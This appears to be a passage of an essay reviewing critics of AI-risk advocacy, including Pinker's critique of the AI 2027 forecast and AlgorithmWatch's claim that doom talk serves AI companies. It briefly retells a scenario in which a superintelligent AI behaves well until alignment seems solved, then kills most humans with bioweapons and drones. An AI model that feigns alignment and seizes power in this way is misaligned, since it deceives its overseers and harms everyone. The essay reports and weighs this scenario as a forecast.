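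The posts appear in a blog post, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges has no such mixed feelings, and claims that the center of AI safety is "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author" and that everyone else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for it. That would make Hinton and Russell part of the smokescreen. Most of the evidence near the start of the post is about Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind, OpenAI and politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders. That influence is real, but teachers and philosophers can have the same kind of influence without leading a cult.

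In the satire about drone-flying dogs, Greenwood complains that safety researchers share houses and parties with the AI company employees they are supposed to keep in check, while experts on ordinary harms lose their jobs. This would be a serious conflict of interest, and someone could investigate it. But Greenwood supports the claim that some of these people attend the same orgies by linking to Gyges's blog, which is also a polemic.

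Greenwood and Andreessen both think AI-risk advocates are too weird to be in charge, but they agree on little else. Greenwood wants more attention to scams, lost jobs and data centers, and thinks the usual slow, boring process of regulation works. Andreessen wants AI companies to build as fast as they can.

### Pinker's criticism

Steven Pinker makes a stronger case by criticizing what the advocates predict. His November 23 essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), begins with *AI 2027*, under the heading "Really? Really?" Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released this scenario in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI behaves well until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. In 2030, when humans get in its way too much, it quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical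 spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

Pinker has a point, because a story with so many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If ten details each have an 80% chance of being right and are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. But the advocates don't need this story to come true. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, counting every way it could happen. To refute that estimate, Pinker has to show that the combined probability of all those ways is low. He tried to do that with his older argument that a superintelligent machine would understand what people want.

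Pinker also notes that 2027 was only about six weeks away. He accurately reports that it was the forecasters' most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have only a 20% chance, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the forecast without refuting it. The date was for the arrival of AGI, and in the scenario the killing comes three years later.

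Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and wrote at length instead. His subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", so he can reject predictions of extinction without disparaging everyone who tries to make AI safer. Readers who disagree with him can look up the scenario and dispute it, which is hard to do with a label like "wacky cult".

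### Do AI companies profit from talk of doom?

Another criticism, which doesn't depend on the cult label, is that fear of extinction serves the companies that build AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The article begins with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new method in talking about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

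Most of the evidence is about timing. Documents on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse as a risk. In 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, executives began warning of catastrophe. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan.

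It is plausible that some executives benefited this way, but the evidence doesn't show that they invented the fear or that it weakened the law. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 followed it. Musk didn't, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed that letter. The final AI Act put extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, so worry about powerful AI led to some additional rules for the largest developers. The comparison with tobacco can support either side. Swoboda and colleagues used it to argue that companies normally play risks down, and Kayser-Bril agrees that no industry had played them up before.

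Andreessen's theory about Bootleggers is a version of the same suspicion. He fears that talk of doom will bring heavy regulation that protects the leading companies from competitors, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks it helps them escape regulation. Both could be partly right if the companies got light rules that they had helped to write. The test is which rules a company asks for and whether they would burden it more than its rivals.

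The theory fits executives who ask for voluntary rules better than it fits the people who spoke up in September 2026. A company that wanted to use fear this way would need to persuade the public that it had the danger under control. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Coxon said private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build it.
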